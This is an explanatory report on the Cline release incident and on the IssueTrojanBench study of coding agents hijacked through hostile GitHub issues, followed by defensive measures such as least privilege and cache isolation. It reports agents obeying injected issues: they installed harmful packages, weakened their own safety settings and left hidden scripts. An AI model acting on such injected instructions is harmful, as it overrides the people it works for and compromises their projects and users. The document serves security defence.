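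StepSecurity's external monitoring system flagged Cline's version 2.3.0 release after 14 minutes. Earlier releases had been published automatically, with a signed record of the code and CI job that produced them, but someone had published this one by hand without such a record. The warning did not stop people from installing it, and the release stayed up for more than seven hours afterwards.

### IssueTrojanBench

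The Cline incident is a single case, and part of its history is uncertain. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested the same kind of danger more systematically by measuring whether coding agents took harmful actions while working on an issue.

They made 696 hostile variants of six ordinary issues from two Python projects, SymPy and Requests. They gave every variant to six combinations of agent and model, for 4,176 runs. The agents were Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, and the models were GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 runs, or 66.5%.

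The blog post *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026) gives the results for each of the attacker's aims:

| Attacker's aim | Runs in which the agent complied |
|---|---|
| Install a harmful software package | 96.6% |
| Weaken the agent's own safety settings | 84.7% |
| Leave behind hidden scripts that would run later | 59.8% |
| Use up the computer's resources | 24.9% |

A project could discard a harmful patch before merging it, but that would not undo most of these actions. A harmful package can run its code as soon as the agent installs it, and weaker safety settings could affect the agent's next task.

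Singh and colleagues found that when an attack failed, it was almost always because the model refused. The software around the model added little protection. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the blog post, at 41.1%, and Codex Desktop with GPT-5.3 Codex had the highest, at 84.8%. The post gives 66.5% for Cursor with the same GPT model, but this may be a mistake, because it is identical to the overall average. If it is correct, it suggests that the surrounding software can affect how often a model refuses.

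The percentages are less precise than 4,176 runs suggests, because all the variants come from six issues. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* warns against using them to rank companies or to estimate the danger from typical issues. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Still, even 41.1% is too high for a project to rely on the model's refusal alone, since an attacker can post more than one issue.

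According to the blog post, firm limits on the agent would work better. Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, blocks network access by default, so it could not download a harmful package even if the model tried to install one. The post includes no test results for Codex CLI. A project that lets the agent download packages for legitimate repairs would also lose some of this protection.

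### Permissions and the task

Such limits apply the security principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Cline's agent had much more access than it needed. The middle column of the table largely follows Khan's advice to the company.

| Permission | Needed to sort issues? | What Cline's agent had |
|---|---|---|
| Read issues and code | Yes | Yes |
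| Label issues and comment on them | Yes | Yes |
| Run commands | Only a few, for working with GitHub | Any command |
| Edit files | No | Yes, in its temporary environment |
| Use the web | No | Yes |
| Write to the cache shared with the release job | No | Yes |

The last permission was easy to overlook. Cline had restricted what the agent could do to the repository, but at the time GitHub gave every job on the main branch access to the same cache, even jobs that did not use one. Someone who checked only the permissions listed in the agent's settings would have thought the agent fairly harmless.

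Microsoft recommends a test called the Agents Rule of Two. An agent in a workflow should never have all three of these abilities at once:

- reading text from people the project doesn't trust;
- reaching secrets or sensitive systems;
- changing things or communicating with the outside world.

Cline's agent had all three: it read strangers' issues, could reach its Claude API key, and could run commands and contact websites. An agent that sorts public issues has to read untrusted text, so the project must remove at least one of the other two abilities. Sorting issues also involves making changes, such as adding labels and comments, so access to secrets is the more natural one to remove.

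Khan recommended publishing Cline's test versions under a separate package name, with tokens that worked only for that package. An attacker who took over the nightly job could then have published a malicious test version but not an ordinary release. Cline instead stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with temporary credentials tied to a particular CI run. After revoking a credential, it also now tests whether the credential still works instead of relying on a management page.

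The company removed its issue-sorting agent. It said any future version would be read-only and unable to run commands.

### Safeguards introduced since

GitHub has closed the path between jobs that Khan described. Since June 2026, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that outsiders can start can read the main branch's cache but not write to it. Some harmless jobs now run more slowly because they can no longer save files for later. The change protects projects whose developers never knew their jobs shared a cache. Developers can now also choose how much cache access each job gets.

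GitHub (2026) also introduced an allow list that controls who can start workflows and which events can trigger them. By late September, it was available to all enterprises, organisations and repositories. Using the list to keep strangers out would not have suited Cline's original design, which was meant to answer them as soon as they posted. A project that does this needs a maintainer to start the agent instead.

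Agents in GitHub's Agentic Workflows hold no secrets and can only propose actions, so an agent that sorts issues would not need direct write access. How well this protects a project depends on which actions the project allows, and these can include merging a pull request automatically, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.

Anthropic had warned about settings like Cline's before the incident. By default, only people with write access can start Claude Code Action. A November 2025 version of Anthropic's *Security* (2025) page called opening it to everyone "RISKY" and recommended this only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. But according to Tenki, a company that sells a code-review tool, Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues used the open setting, and other projects copied it. Developers often start from an example, so an unsafe one can make a warning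 much less effective.

Anthropic also added a protection that hides secrets from the commands its agent runs when outsiders can start it. Microsoft found that the agent's tool for reading files lacked this protection and could expose the project's Anthropic key. Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May.

GitHub's newer design can also fail if a project gives an agent too much access. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a weakness that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. In a demonstration, Noma used a public issue to take control of an agent that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post public comments. The agent could leak information without a password or publishing token because it already had permission to read the private code. A project can prevent this by letting the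 agent read only the repository whose issues it sorts.
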